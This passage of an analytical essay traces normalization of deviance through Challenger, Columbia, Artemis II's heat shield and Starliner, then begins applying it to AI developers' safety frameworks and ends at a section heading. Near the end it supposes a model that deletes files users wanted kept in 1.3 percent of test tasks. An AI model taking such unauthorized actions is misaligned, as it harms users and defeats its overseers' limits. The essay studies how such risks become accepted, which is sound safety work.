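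| Foam, from 1993 | "In-family"; after the 1997 damage, reduced to an "acceptable level" | Nine flights go ahead during the trial of corrections |
| Foam, October 2002 | An "action" instead of an anomaly, then an "accepted risk" | Node 2 deadline; station crew close to its 180-day limit |
| Foam, January 2003 | Final status in flight: "out-of-family" to the contractor, a maintenance matter to managers | No spare days left before Node 2; managers turn to the next launch |

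## Normalization of deviance and how it differs from justified learning

Diane Vaughan began her research on Challenger looking for a case of misconduct in which an organization had broken its own rules, and the Presidential Commission's report seemed to describe one. "It looked like you had amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind," she recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. After reading the records behind the report at the National Archives, she concluded that the commission had misunderstood the language NASA's managers used, and therefore how they made decisions. NASA had a clear procedure and consistently followed it. The rules even provided for the waivers, which had sounded like violations.

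In her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she tries to explain how people can follow the rules and still come to accept the danger those rules exist to catch.

### A standard that moves with each review

Vaughan found that NASA and Thiokol went through the same five steps again and again:

1. A test or a flight produced a signal of potential danger, such as an eroded O-ring.
2. Somebody acknowledged the danger in an official act, for example by opening a problem report.
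3. Engineers reviewed the evidence.
4. Managers officially accepted the risk.
5. NASA launched the shuttle.

Reviewers compared each new signal with what they had accepted in the previous round, and the change was usually small enough to defend. If each review tolerates 20 percent more damage than the one before, nobody has to approve a large increase, but after nine reviews the organization tolerates more than five times as much damage as it did at the start (1.2⁹ ≈ 5.2). NASA engineers changed their minds about the O-rings repeatedly and for stated reasons, but the organization never registered how much its standard had changed in total.

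The word "deviance" describes an outsider's view. The people doing the work thought they were conforming, because the standard had shifted to include the damage they had come to accept. The main reason to think an audit might help is that an outsider who still applies the original standard can see a departure that insiders no longer see.

One of the three causes Vaughan gave was the culture of the work group, the engineers and managers at Marshall and Thiokol who dealt with the joint for years. They developed a shared way of interpreting damage. Once they had agreed that a joint with some erosion was acceptable, they interpreted each new result on that basis.

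She called another cause the culture of production. People across NASA and its contractors took it for granted that they would fly imperfect hardware on a tight budget and schedule, that procedures and the chain of command mattered, and that a technical claim needed numbers behind it. Engineers weighed the schedule without being ordered to, because doing so was part of being a competent engineer.

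The remaining cause was structural secrecy, Vaughan's term for the way division of labour and hierarchy keep information from decision-makers even when everyone does their job honestly and nobody hides anything. In the O-ring briefing of February 1985, for example, top managers needed a summary, and the summary left out the temperature. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a short notice of the book on a US health agency's patient-safety site, describes "a tendency toward secrecy within silos", which could wrongly suggest concealment.

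### Whether the managers gambled

Vaughan had expected to find what sociologists call "amoral calculators", managers who violate a safety norm when they calculate that they will gain more than they lose. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the people in Vaughan's account, who were competent and sincerely believed the launch was safe because their organization kept giving them information that supported that belief. An auditor would look for different evidence in each case. Amoral calculators know more than they admit in the documents they sign, so their private messages might contradict the official file, whereas the messages and the file may agree in an organization that has normalized deviance.

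The O-ring history up to the summer of 1985 mostly supports Vaughan's account. That August, Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on every known case of erosion, which managers who were secretly gambling would probably not have done. Even Roger Boisjoly, who wrote an alarmed memo about the O-rings, had accepted flights within past experience.

The last weeks before the launch fit Vaughan's account less well. A Thiokol manager, at someone else's request, asked NASA to close a problem that he was still trying to solve. On the night before the launch, according to the Presidential Commission, a senior Thiokol executive told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then decided without the engineers. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan's explanation should have relied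 on power rather than culture.

Perrow's account explains that night better. The engineers had noticed the danger, said so and put a temperature limit in writing, and people with more authority overrode them. Vaughan's account better explains why the joint was still in use in January 1986, and why the engineers' objection achieved so little after they had agreed for years that damage was acceptable. She never denied that the schedule mattered. She and her critics disagree about whether managers consciously traded safety for it or had absorbed it so thoroughly that they no longer saw a trade.

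The evidence cannot fully settle this. Much of what investigators know about the managers' beliefs comes from testimony given after seven people had died, when every witness had a reason to claim sincerity. The Columbia investigation reached conclusions much like Vaughan's, but the board had brought her into its work, so its report is only partly independent support for them.

### Neighbouring ideas

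Later writers have used the term more broadly. *Reduction of Normalization of Deviation (NoD) Using a Socio-Technical Systems Approach* (Xu et al., 2024) defines it as a process in which deviations from "correct or proper" decisions, behaviors or conditions gradually become the norm. This covers ordinary rule-breaking, such as when a clinician frees the operating room sooner by disconnecting a patient's monitor before the anesthesia has worn off. To apply the definition, an auditor must also know the correct decision in advance. An auditor can more easily measure a departure from the organization's own standard, because that only requires finding out what the standard was.

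Groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis popularized in 1972, occurs when a close-knit group's wish for agreement overrides its judgment. It is a more plausible description of a single bad meeting than of the O-ring decisions, which took about nine years, involved several organizations, and met open disagreement from the beginning.

Scott Snook's "practical drift" is closer to normalization of deviance. In *Friendly Fire* (2000) he studied how US fighter pilots came to shoot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. The units involved had slowly moved away from the written procedures in their daily work, while the procedures stayed the same. To find practical drift, an auditor has to watch people work and compare what they do with the manual. NASA's paperwork changed along with its practice, so an auditor who compared the two in 1985 might have found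 a good match. To see the departure, the auditor would have to compare the 1985 paperwork with that of 1977.

Sidney Dekker's "drift into failure" is the broadest of these ideas. An organization under competitive pressure moves toward the limit of safe operation in small steps, and each step makes the next easier to justify. Jens Rasmussen had described a similar migration in 1997, driven by the search for productivity and profit. Vaughan's account is narrower and easier to audit than either of these because it must involve an anomaly that somebody noticed, reviewed and approved.

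### What a review of 33 studies could establish

Vaughan developed the concept by studying one organization. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) examines how researchers have used it elsewhere. A search of four databases in February 2021 found 147 distinct results, and the review kept 33 studies of safety in dangerous industries. Fourteen were about healthcare, nine were about energy and industrial processing, and ten covered other fields such as rail, aviation and firefighting. The review excluded papers that discussed only the space shuttle.

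One researcher coded the relevant passages, and the team grouped the codes into seven themes, including production pressure, leadership and a lack of negative consequences. Production pressure appeared in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. Risk normalization, a growing tolerance of danger, appeared in eight of the nine energy and processing papers but only three of the healthcare ones. The team arranged the themes in a cycle, in which a deviation without bad consequences makes the next deviation more likely, and described this model as preliminary and untested.

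Some of the underlying studies involved direct observation. In one, researchers observed and interviewed railway workers and found that on some journeys drivers routinely ran under caution signals the whole way, so the signals had lost much of their value as warnings. But most of the literature consisted of conceptual articles, accident reports and case studies. The team counted 21 studies that relied on secondary data and 13 that did not, but these add up to 34, one more than the 33 studies they included. They did not grade the quality of the studies because they considered the usual tools unsuited to conceptual papers.

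Barkett and colleagues overstate this review's findings when they cite it as "consistent evidence" of the same dynamics in every sector examined. The review team selected papers that already discussed normalization of deviance or of risk, so finding the theme in every sector is unsurprising. The review establishes that writers in many industries recognize the pattern and associate it with similar working conditions. It cannot show how common the pattern is, what causes it, or how many organizations under the same pressure avoid it.

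It also did not compare harmful acceptance decisions with sound ones, and without that comparison the concept is open to a serious objection.

### The objection that drift looks like learning

Sedlar and colleagues discuss a 2013 analysis of shuttle anomalies by Robin Dillon and others. It found that reported anomalies fell as missions accumulated before each of the two accidents. Dillon's team thought that staff had probably stopped reporting problems they had grown used to. But reports would also fall if engineers were fixing the problems, so the decline could have either cause.

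The general argument goes like this:

1. Nobody can predict everything about a new and complex technology, so an organization that uses one must sometimes revise its standards.
2. A justified revision goes through the same steps as drift: a surprise, a review, a written argument and a formal acceptance.
3. People have to decide before they know how the next operation will turn out.
4. Observers usually call a series of decisions drift only after an accident, and they study cases that ended in one.
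5. Therefore nobody can tell drift from learning before an accident happens.

The first and third premises are hard to dispute, and the fourth fairly describes much of the literature. Barkett and colleagues, for example, chose three famous disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often the same dynamics end in failure.

The conclusion still does not follow, because the second premise is only about procedure. Two acceptance decisions can go through identical steps while one rests on a good experiment and the other on the fact that nothing went wrong last time. Whether an accident follows doesn't settle which decision was justified either, since a well-founded decision can precede an accident through bad luck, and NASA's badly founded decisions about foam led to no accident for more than twenty years. The difference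 between learning and drift must therefore lie in the reasons people had when they decided, and an auditor can ask for those at any time.

Four questions about those reasons seem promising. Did the organization learn something about the cause, or did it only avoid a disaster? Did anyone compare the new standard with the original one? Who had to prove their case? Did standards change after safety findings, or when a deadline or a competitor made it harder to stop?

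### What 24 safe flights could prove

Shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last launch, but that record was weak evidence of safety. If each flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of losing the shuttle, there would still have been about a 38% chance of 24 flights without a loss.

Suppose every flight has the same unknown probability *p* of destroying the shuttle, and that one flight does not affect another. The probability of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)^24. To find the largest risk that remains reasonably compatible with the record, set this equal to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

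*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

At the usual 95 percent confidence level, 24 safe flights cannot rule out a risk of about 11.7 percent per flight, or more than one in nine. The true risk may have been much lower, but the flight record alone could not show that. An upper bound below 1 percent would have required 299 flights without a loss. By the same formula, the 112 flights cited in the foam argument of October 2002 were, on their own, consistent with a risk of up to 2.6 percent per flight, or about one in 38.

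The calculation assumes that all flights were equally risky, which was untrue of the O-rings because the weather varied. Here the records contained a good deal of information about the cause, but the discussion on the night before the launch covered only the flights with field-joint damage. There were seven, four of them between 53 and 63 degrees Fahrenheit and three between 70 and 75, which does not look like much of a pattern. The undamaged flights supply the missing half. Engineers had data for 23 of the 24 flights:

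| Temperature of the joints | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63 degrees | 4 | 0 |
| 66 to 81 degrees | 3 | 16 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been 7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20, or about 0.4 percent. This slightly overstates the evidence for a temperature effect, since it is easy to choose a convenient cutoff after seeing the data.

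The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley avoided a dividing line in their 1989 article *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*. They fitted a curve that gives the probability *p* of damage to any one of the six primary O-rings in the field joints at a temperature *T*. Their estimate was roughly

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = 5.09 − 0.116*T*

where the logarithm is the natural one. At 70 degrees this gives a probability of about 5 percent per ring. At 31 degrees, the temperature of the joint when Challenger launched, it gives 82 percent, so one would expect damage to about five of the six rings. Most damaged joints had still held, so they also estimated the probability that a field joint would fail catastrophically. It was at least 13 percent at 31 degrees, and waiting for a 60-degree day would have brought it down to about 2 percent.

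These figures are uncertain because no shuttle had flown with its joints below 53 degrees. The cold could plausibly have damaged anywhere from about one ring to all six. But that uncertainty was a reason to wait. A University of Waterloo teaching note uses the article to show students what can happen when people judge a trend from only part of the data.

The method was not unusual in 1986, but NASA had little interest in it. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) attributes the remark "Statistics don't count for anything" to Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability. After the accident, a National Academies committee auditing NASA's hazard analysis used the O-ring record to show how trend analysis and probability estimates could have been applied.

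Asking for causal evidence is a good test, though it would not have caught everything. Thiokol's 1984 gas-jet theory gave a causal explanation for O-ring erosion, backed by a calculated limit and a laboratory test, so accepting the erosion looked a lot like justified learning at the time.

The difference became visible in 1985, when the theory did not account for the blow-by in January and the erosion in April far exceeded the theory's limit. If NASA had accepted erosion because of the theory, it should have stopped accepting it when the theory failed, but it kept flying. An auditor can therefore ask what result would have made the organization change its mind, whether anyone wrote that down beforehand, and what people did when the result came in.

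### Baselines, burdens of proof and dates

Comparing each decision with the original baseline is the most direct way to counter Vaughan's cycle, because it shows the total change that a series of small steps hides. This comparison would have flagged the O-rings by early 1984, when NASA first formally accepted some erosion.

It would also flag every sensible revision. First standards are often guesses, and some are needlessly strict. In a paper that Sedlar and colleagues reviewed, Larry Heimann argued that organizations tend to begin with cautious limits, have few accidents, and then focus on precautions that seem to waste time and money. Sometimes those precautions really are wasteful. So the auditor should expect a strong justification in the file when the distance from the baseline is large, but the distance doesn't show whether the file contains one.

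It is hard to judge where the burden of proof lies. Barkett and colleagues argue that NASA's engineers once had to show that a flight was safe, but that schedule pressure gradually reversed this burden until, by 1986, those who wanted to stop a flight had to show that it was unsafe. Thiokol's engineers faced a demand for evidence the night before the Challenger launch. But engineers are supposed to ask each other for evidence, and Vaughan saw that demand as part of NASA's normal technical culture.

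Unequal treatment of the two sides reveals the reversal. The engineers could not prove that the O-rings would fail at the forecast temperature, but nobody had shown that they would seal. Thiokol's test at 50 degrees suggested that they might not seal. During Columbia's flight, engineers had to show that pictures of the wing were needed before anyone would request them, even though the pictures were the best available evidence of that need.

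Dates are the weakest of the four tests when used on a single decision, because an auditor of any busy program will find some decisions that fall just before a deadline by coincidence. Headquarters signed the waiver for the booster joint a week before a launch, but at nine launches a year, about one day in six falls in the week before a launch. A run of decisions is more informative. If limits regularly loosen just before deadlines, and people can name no new finding that prompted the change, the schedule is the more likely explanation. The joint's record includes one change prompted by evidence and another made close to a launch. New test results led Marshall to make the rating stricter in December 1982, and Headquarters gave permission to fly anyway when a shuttle was nearly ready to launch.

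### The Artemis heat shield

NASA recently decided to accept a heat shield problem, a decision that critics compared directly with Challenger and whose outcome is now known. In late 2022 an uncrewed Orion capsule flew around the Moon on the Artemis I mission. Its heat shield consisted of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material designed to char and wear away evenly during re-entry. Instead, the shield lost chunks of charred material in more than 100 places.

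NASA's Office of Inspector General (NASA OIG, 2024) reported that the heat shield damage and two other anomalies posed "significant risks to the safety of the crew" and that NASA needed to resolve them before Artemis II, the first Artemis flight with astronauts. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Identifies Root Cause of Orion Heat Shield Char Loss*, the public learned how bad the damage was only from the photographs in that report.

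In December 2024 NASA published an explanation for the cracks in Orion's heat shield. The capsule had dipped into the atmosphere, skipped back out and then re-entered. Between the dips, the shield's Avcoat material stayed hot enough to produce gas but not hot enough to form the porous char that would have let the gas escape, so pressure built up and cracked the material. NASA decided to fly Artemis II with the shield it had already built, on a path that would shorten the time between dips, and to make more permeable blocks for later missions.

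NASA had much better causal evidence for this than it had for the O-rings. Engineers took about 200 samples from the damaged shield and ran 121 thermal tests, some of which reproduced the cracking. A few areas of the Artemis I shield happened to be permeable and did not crack, which provided a comparison within a single flight. The investigators could also explain that ground tests before the flight had missed the problem because they used higher heating rates, at which the porous char forms properly.

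Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the independent review team, acknowledged that the shield did not meet the original standard. "This is a deviant heat shield," he said in an interview quoted by KEYT, though he believed that NASA "has its arms around the problem". TechSpot reports that his doubts eased when he saw how closely a computer model of the cracking matched the flight data and laboratory tests. That match deserves some caution, because NASA had tuned the model with Artemis I data and laboratory tests.

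Another former astronaut, the heat-shield specialist Charles Camarda, thought NASA was repeating its old mistakes. Camarda (2026), in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, made several specific objections:

- The model could indicate where a crack might start but could not predict how cracks grow or when chunks break off. He compared it with the model of O-ring erosion that Thiokol had used before Challenger.
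- Avcoat had already cracked and shed pieces in a laboratory test in 2019, and the program had dismissed the result.
- Some 40 to 45 percent of the medium and large chunks had come off during the first dip, before the phase that NASA blamed. Changing the path would therefore "do little" to prevent further losses.

The baseline test gives a mixed result. NASA treated the damage as a problem to solve and planned a different shield for the mission after Artemis II, so it was making a temporary exception without giving up the standard. But the Artemis II shield was even less permeable than the one that had cracked, which, by NASA's own theory, made it more likely to crack. According to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, NASA had made it less permeable so that the bonds would be easier to test.

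NASA does worse on the burden of proof, at least if Camarda's account is right. He attended a meeting at headquarters on 8 January 2026, expecting to discuss the technical case. By his account, the NASA administrator, Jared Isaacman, opened by declaring the decision final, and Camarda had no chance to present his objections. He had been given one day to read the documents, and the published version of the independent review was almost entirely redacted. This is one participant's version, and he had been criticizing the program for years. But the redactions alone would stop an outsider from checking how the reviewers reached agreement.

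The schedule influenced the choice of remedy. By the time the inspector general's report appeared, replacing the shield would have significantly delayed a mission that was already years late, according to Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*. NASA also gave a technical reason, that a new manufacturing process would bring its own uncertainties, and both reasons may be true. Ed Pope, a heat-shield engineer interviewed for the same article, expected the mission to succeed but put the risk of a heat-shield failure between one in five and one in 50.

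Artemis II flew in 2026 and its four astronauts came home safely, but their return is weak evidence about who was right about the risk. The crew's chance of a safe return was 80 percent under Pope's highest risk estimate and 98 percent under his lowest, so a safe landing is only about 1.2 times as likely under the lowest estimate as under the highest.

The condition of the shield is better evidence. NASA found nine spots of char loss, compared with 103 on Artemis I. Camarda had predicted that the new path would make little difference, and the less permeable material should, if anything, have made the damage worse. We would expect such a sharp fall if NASA's explanation was broadly correct. The fall does not resolve Camarda's complaints about how the agency treated dissent. NASA was also judging its own predictions when it announced that the shield had performed as expected, and it did not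 say in the announcement how many spots it had predicted. Engineers are still analyzing samples.

On the evidence so far, this was closer to learning than to drift, although the schedule influenced the choice of remedy. Whether it stays that way depends on what NASA now counts as normal. Before Artemis I, engineers did not expect any chunks of char to break off, but nine losses now fall within expectations. The redesigned shield will fly first on Artemis III, which is due to stay in low Earth orbit next year and will re-enter more slowly than a capsule returning from the Moon. An undamaged shield after that flight would be weak evidence that the design can withstand a lunar return, much as warm-weather launches were weak evidence that the O-rings were safe in the cold. When a crew returns from the Moon behind the new material, an auditor would want to know whether NASA compares any damage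 with the nine spots on Artemis II or with the original expectation of none.

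## What NASA's safety reviewers saw before and after the accidents

NASA employed people to catch the risks that its launch managers had come to accept. It had safety offices at headquarters and at its centers, an advisory panel created by Congress, and occasionally a special team appointed after a close call. Their record is the closest thing to a test of whether reviewers can detect a growing acceptance of risk in time.

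Reviewers can fail in four ways, all of which happened at NASA, and each calls for a different remedy. They may never examine the part that has the problem, or they may see only a summary that omits it. They may notice a pattern without realizing that it is dangerous. Or they may give a clear warning that nobody acts on.

### The safety offices before Challenger

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident called NASA's safety program silent because, after many hours of testimony, no witness had mentioned the safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference the night before the launch, and none sat on the Mission Management Team.

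NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency and had a headquarters staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of the hardware that the safety office was supposed to check. Johnson, the center in Houston that ran the shuttle program, had plenty of safety engineers, but they lacked expertise in Marshall's boosters.

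They also stopped receiving the information. Until March 1983, project managers had to report every problem and trend in flight-critical hardware to the program's managers in Houston. The program then limited the requirement to problems with shared hardware and with the connections between parts of the shuttle. Johnson's own safety director, Martin Raines, proposed the change and later said the old rule was unproductive now that the shuttle was operational. Throughout 1984 and 1985, as O-ring damage became common, Marshall sent its monthly problem list to only one person at Johnson, an engineer in flight control.

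Senior managers had to rely on briefings. Jesse Moore, who chaired the top-level readiness review in July 1985, heard that two O-rings had eroded on the April flight and that a higher leak-check pressure would reduce or eliminate the erosion. He considered the matter closed. Nobody told him that NASA had already used this pressure on four nozzle joints and found erosion in all four. The commission concluded that Moore had been unintentionally misled, which is what Vaughan means by structural secrecy.

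The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel was better placed to investigate for itself. Congress created it after a 1967 fire killed three Apollo astronauts, and at most four of its nine members could come from NASA. But the panel spread its attention widely. In 1974 it wrote that a broad examination of programs and their management gave it more confidence than an inquiry into safety alone. Once the shuttle was flying, the panel studied the landing gear, the tires, a lighter fuel tank, the booster nozzles and a new type of booster motor. The commission found no sign that the panel had ever examined the booster joint.

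According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the panel told NASA in 1985 that the shuttle was not an operational vehicle and that the agency should stop treating it as one. This warning was important and correct, but NASA did not act on it. The warning also described a general attitude, so even a manager who fully agreed with it would not have known which part of the shuttle to worry about.

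The Challenger investigators thought it unfair to blame a panel with such a broad remit for missing a problem with one joint. They wanted a working-level group concerned only with flight safety. NASA once had a similar group, the Crew Safety Panel, which met 24 times between 1974 and 1978. NASA had intended it only for the development and test-flight years and let it lapse.

### What the 1999 assessment team found

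NASA strengthened its safety organization after Challenger, then cut it again in the 1990s to save money. In 1995 the advisory panel questioned how staff were defining "out-of-family" problems, which were supposed to get extra attention. In 1996 it warned that audits and performance figures could not replace NASA safety staff on the floor.

NASA ordered a much closer examination after a launch in July 1999 nearly went badly wrong. Five seconds after liftoff, a damaged wire short-circuited and knocked out the primary control computer of one main engine and the backup computer of another, leaving each with only one working computer. A metal pin had also shot out of one engine's injector and punctured three cooling tubes, causing a fuel leak. The engines shut down 0.15 seconds early, but the shuttle still reached orbit.

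Henry McDonald, the director of NASA's Ames Research Center, led the team that NASA appointed that September. Its report, *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (2000), includes one of the clearest descriptions of drift anyone at the agency had written.

Technicians used pins like this one to plug damaged tubes that carry liquid oxygen into the engine. Friction held the pins in place. Nineteen had come out during ground tests, all but one of them the first time the engine fired after the repair, so an engine with a new pin needed a test firing before flight. But none of the 19 had ruptured a nozzle, and engineers came to regard a lost pin as harmless. NASA flew engines with untested pins on six earlier missions without incident. Pinning became a "standard repair", so senior managers did not see it.

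The team estimated the chance of losing a pin at about one in ten. If each of those six flights carried that risk, there was still a 53 percent chance (0.9⁶) that none of them would lose a pin. The team warned the program against "the tendency to accept risk solely because of prior success".

When the team searched the problem-tracking database for the lost pins, it found only three of the ten known incidents. It also found:

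- more than 500 waivers in force for the July 1999 flight, many of them dating from 1988. Managers rarely looked at a waiver again, and readiness reviews did not discuss those that the program had already approved;
- a fall in the number of problems reported at the Kennedy launch site after 1995. The team could not tell whether the hardware had improved or whether fewer inspectors were finding less;
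- a cut at Marshall in 1995 from 150 safety support contractors to 80, which ended the statistical tracking of main-engine problems.

The team got these good findings largely from records and briefings in about three months, and an auditor could do much the same elsewhere. But the team knew where to start because a pin had just punctured an engine.

The team's own judgment about the next launch was less rigorous. When the program asked whether it was ready to fly again, the team decided that a suitable test was whether the next flight would be less risky than, for example, the one in July. This was a very low baseline, because the July flight had come close to disaster. The team was also pleased when the next mission produced only two orbiter anomalies, although it had warned in the same report that a drop in reported problems might be a bad sign.

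NASA acted on some of the advice, strengthening quality inspection at Kennedy and following the team's specific recommendations for the next launch. In a statement carried by SpaceNews, the head of NASA's spaceflight office said that the report "fully endorsed" further flights once NASA had dealt with the immediate recommendations. The team had written more cautiously that its condition for the next launch "appeared to have been satisfied".

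McDonald (2003) told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) that his team had made more than 90 findings (*Statement of Henry McDonald on appearing before the CAIB, March 6, 2003*). The board found that NASA still had no systematic way to identify trends, and that its problem-tracking systems were still either overloaded or underused.

### Who warned about foam

McDonald's team did not examine the foam. The NASA report's chapter on structures has the external tank in its title, but according to the text, the reviews did not cover the tank. The few paragraphs on it are about cracks in its metal. In the same chapter, the team commended past improvements to the orbiter's heat shield. The team had little time and had concentrated on the orbiter, and it suggested that another independent group might need to examine the tank and the boosters.

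Two outside risk analysts, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck, had come much closer to anticipating the Columbia accident. They studied the shuttle's tiles for NASA and reported in 1990 that a small share of them accounted for most of the risk. They recommended that NASA reinforce the insulation on the tank and boosters, because pieces that came loose at launch could hit those tiles. NASA continued to accept foam loss. Their study focused on tiles, and the foam that hit Columbia struck the carbon panels on the wing's edge, but they had connected loose foam with the loss of an orbiter 13 years before the accident.

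Richard Blomberg, who had recently chaired the advisory panel, told Congress in April 2002 that he had never been so concerned about the shuttle's safety. He was talking mainly about budgets and postponed improvements, and his testimony would not have led anyone to examine the ramp on the left side of the tank.

NASA's safety staff were best placed to see the foam problem because they attended the meetings where managers discussed it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) describes safety staff who often accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do one. During Columbia's last flight, it says, safety representatives attended both the engineers' and the managers' meetings but "simply listened and concurred". The failure in 1986 was different because nobody had invited safety staff to the meetings.

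Routine review sometimes works. NASA grounded shuttles over damaged wiring and cracked parts, for example. But a hazard that someone catches and fixes rarely leads to a public investigation, so the published cases overrepresent failures.

### The reforms after Columbia

The Columbia investigators wanted to take decisions about safety standards away from people who had a launch date to meet. *Organizational Structure*, which applies their findings across the agency, quotes their call for an independent technical authority with "complete control over specifications and requirements, and waivers to them". The investigators also wanted this authority to decide what counted as an anomaly. Under that arrangement, the shuttle program could not have decided by itself in October 2002 to classify a large foam strike as an "action" rather than an anomaly.

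NASA set up a version of the technical authority that required senior engineers outside a program's chain of command to agree to changes in the program's technical requirements. It also opened the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in Virginia in 2003. The center can run tests and analyses with its own budget rather than the program's, and anyone at NASA can bring it a problem. Thiokol's engineers in 1986 and the team that wanted pictures of Columbia's wing had both needed evidence that their managers would not help them get. The center was meant to make such cases less likely. NASA also surveyed its culture in 2004.

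These changes help most when somebody has already noticed a danger, because they give a worried engineer money for tests and someone else to appeal to.

### Foam comes off again in 2005

An outside group, the Return to Flight Task Group, checked whether NASA had carried out the 15 recommendations that the Columbia investigators wanted completed before the next launch. In June 2005 it judged that NASA had not fully met three of them, including the one on stopping debris from the tank. The group could advise NASA but could not stop a launch.

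Discovery lifted off on 26 July 2005. About two minutes later, a piece of foam weighing almost a pound broke off the tank but missed the orbiter. NASA had removed the ramps that shed the foam on Columbia's last flight. This piece came from a different ramp, which engineers had considered changing but decided to leave alone. New cameras recorded the loss, and NASA suspended further launches the next day.

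Reviewers had identified the general danger in time, but only a flight showed which piece of foam would come off. NASA reacted far better than in 2002, when it had launched again within weeks of a large foam loss. Even so, several members of the task group, including O'Leary and Wegner, wrote that checking the recommendations one by one gave an incomplete picture of NASA's return to flight, and they added a separate account of "persistent cultural symptoms".

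The reforms faced a harder test at the next launch, in July 2006. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both opposed launching until NASA had redesigned some smaller foam ramps. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because a crew with a damaged shuttle could take shelter on the space station. Griffin's decision is open to dispute, but he knew about the objection and publicly took responsibility for rejecting it, whereas the people who approved the Challenger launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers opposed it.

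### Water in a helmet

On 16 July 2013 the Italian astronaut Luca Parmitano was working outside the space station when water began to collect in his helmet. It spread over his eyes and nose, and he had to find his way back to the airlock partly from memory. More than a liter had leaked in, and he could have drowned.

A week earlier, he had come back from another spacewalk in the same suit with water in the helmet. The crew and ground controllers blamed his drinking bag and replaced it, and NASA sent him out again without finding out whether the bag had leaked. The water had come from the suit's cooling system, where contamination had blocked a device that separates water from air.

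NASA's investigation board reported that people working on the station had come to regard small amounts of water in a helmet as normal. It also found that they were reluctant to formally report anomalies because they expected the process to take a lot of work. This was normalization of deviance in almost its original form, exposed by a near-drowning ten years after Columbia. The technical authority and the engineering center could do little about a leak that nobody had reported to them as unexplained.

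### Starliner's thrusters

Boeing built the Starliner capsule under contract to NASA to carry astronauts to the space station. On its first uncrewed flight, in 2019, a software error made it burn too much fuel to reach the station. NASA and Boeing formed a team to examine three main problems: two coding errors and a loss of communication with the ground. Aerospace America reports that the capsule reached the station on its second uncrewed flight, in 2022, but three of its thrusters failed.

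NASA put two astronauts aboard for the third flight, in June 2024. As they approached the station, five thrusters shut down, and for a time the capsule could not fully control its position and orientation. SpaceQ reports that troubleshooting during the approach brought back four of the five, so the capsule could dock. Investigators later thought the most likely causes were propellant turning partly to vapor and a Teflon valve part deforming until it restricted the flow.

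NASA then cautiously brought the capsule back empty in September 2024, although Boeing believed it was safe for the crew. The astronauts came home on another spacecraft after nine months. NASA did not charter an independent investigation until February 2025. It published the result a year later and classified the flight as a "Type A" mishap. Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters* (2026) points out that Challenger and Columbia are in the same category. The category also covers costly damage without injuries, so the label is weak evidence of how close the crew came to dying. But NASA took 20 months to apply it, and for most of that time an auditor searching NASA's files for major mishaps would not have found this one.

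Jared Isaacman, who became administrator in December 2025, blamed both Boeing and NASA. According to The Space Review, he said the most troubling failure was in "decision making and leadership" rather than hardware. He said investigators of the two earlier flights had often stopped before finding even the direct cause, and had settled for a fix or "accepted the issue as an unexplained anomaly". Although he was criticizing his predecessors rather than himself, the thruster failures of 2022 and 2024 support his account. He also told staff that the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel would brief Congress within a week, according to NASASpaceflight (2026).

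The reviewers in this case knew that thrusters had failed in 2022, but NASA put a crew aboard before anyone had established why. McDonald's team had complained about the same habit in 2000, when NASA reported that shuttle staff were declaring too many faults "unexplained anomalies" so that electronic equipment could fly again. An auditor can count the faults closed this way without knowing how a thruster works, and can ask what would cause each one to be reopened.

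## Accepted anomalies and failed checks at AI developers

Before counting the anomalies that an AI developer has closed without explanation, an auditor has to decide what qualifies as an anomaly at that company. NASA's engineers wrote most of their specifications before anything flew, but the oldest AI safety frameworks date only from 2023, and the companies that wrote them keep revising them.

### What would count as deviance

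Suppose a developer's test plan forbids releasing any model that takes unauthorized actions, such as deleting files the user wanted to keep, in more than 1 percent of test tasks. A new model does so in 1.3 percent, and managers release it with a written explanation. This acceptance decision may be a good one. Normalization of deviance occurs if the next few models also exceed the limit, managers accept each of them, and staff come to treat the higher rate as ordinary or rewrite the plan to allow it.

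An auditor therefore needs evidence of a standard the developer wrote beforehand, a departure that somebody noticed, a decision to accept it, and enough repetition to change the standard. The standard could be a threshold in the safety framework, a pass mark in a test plan, a description of how the model should behave, or a prediction staff recorded before a test. An outsider's view of what would be safe doesn't qualify, so a company that never promised to test for a danger may be reckless without having departed from a standard of its own.

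A company with vague standards can hardly deviate from them. New standards cause a different problem. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published nine versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between September 2023 and July 2026. When it announced the fifth version, Anthropic (2026) said it had deliberately left the safeguards for the most capable models largely undefined at first. If part of a standard was a placeholder, departing from that part later is weaker evidence of drift than O-ring erosion, which NASA's designers had not expected.

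### Filing new behaviour under a familiar label

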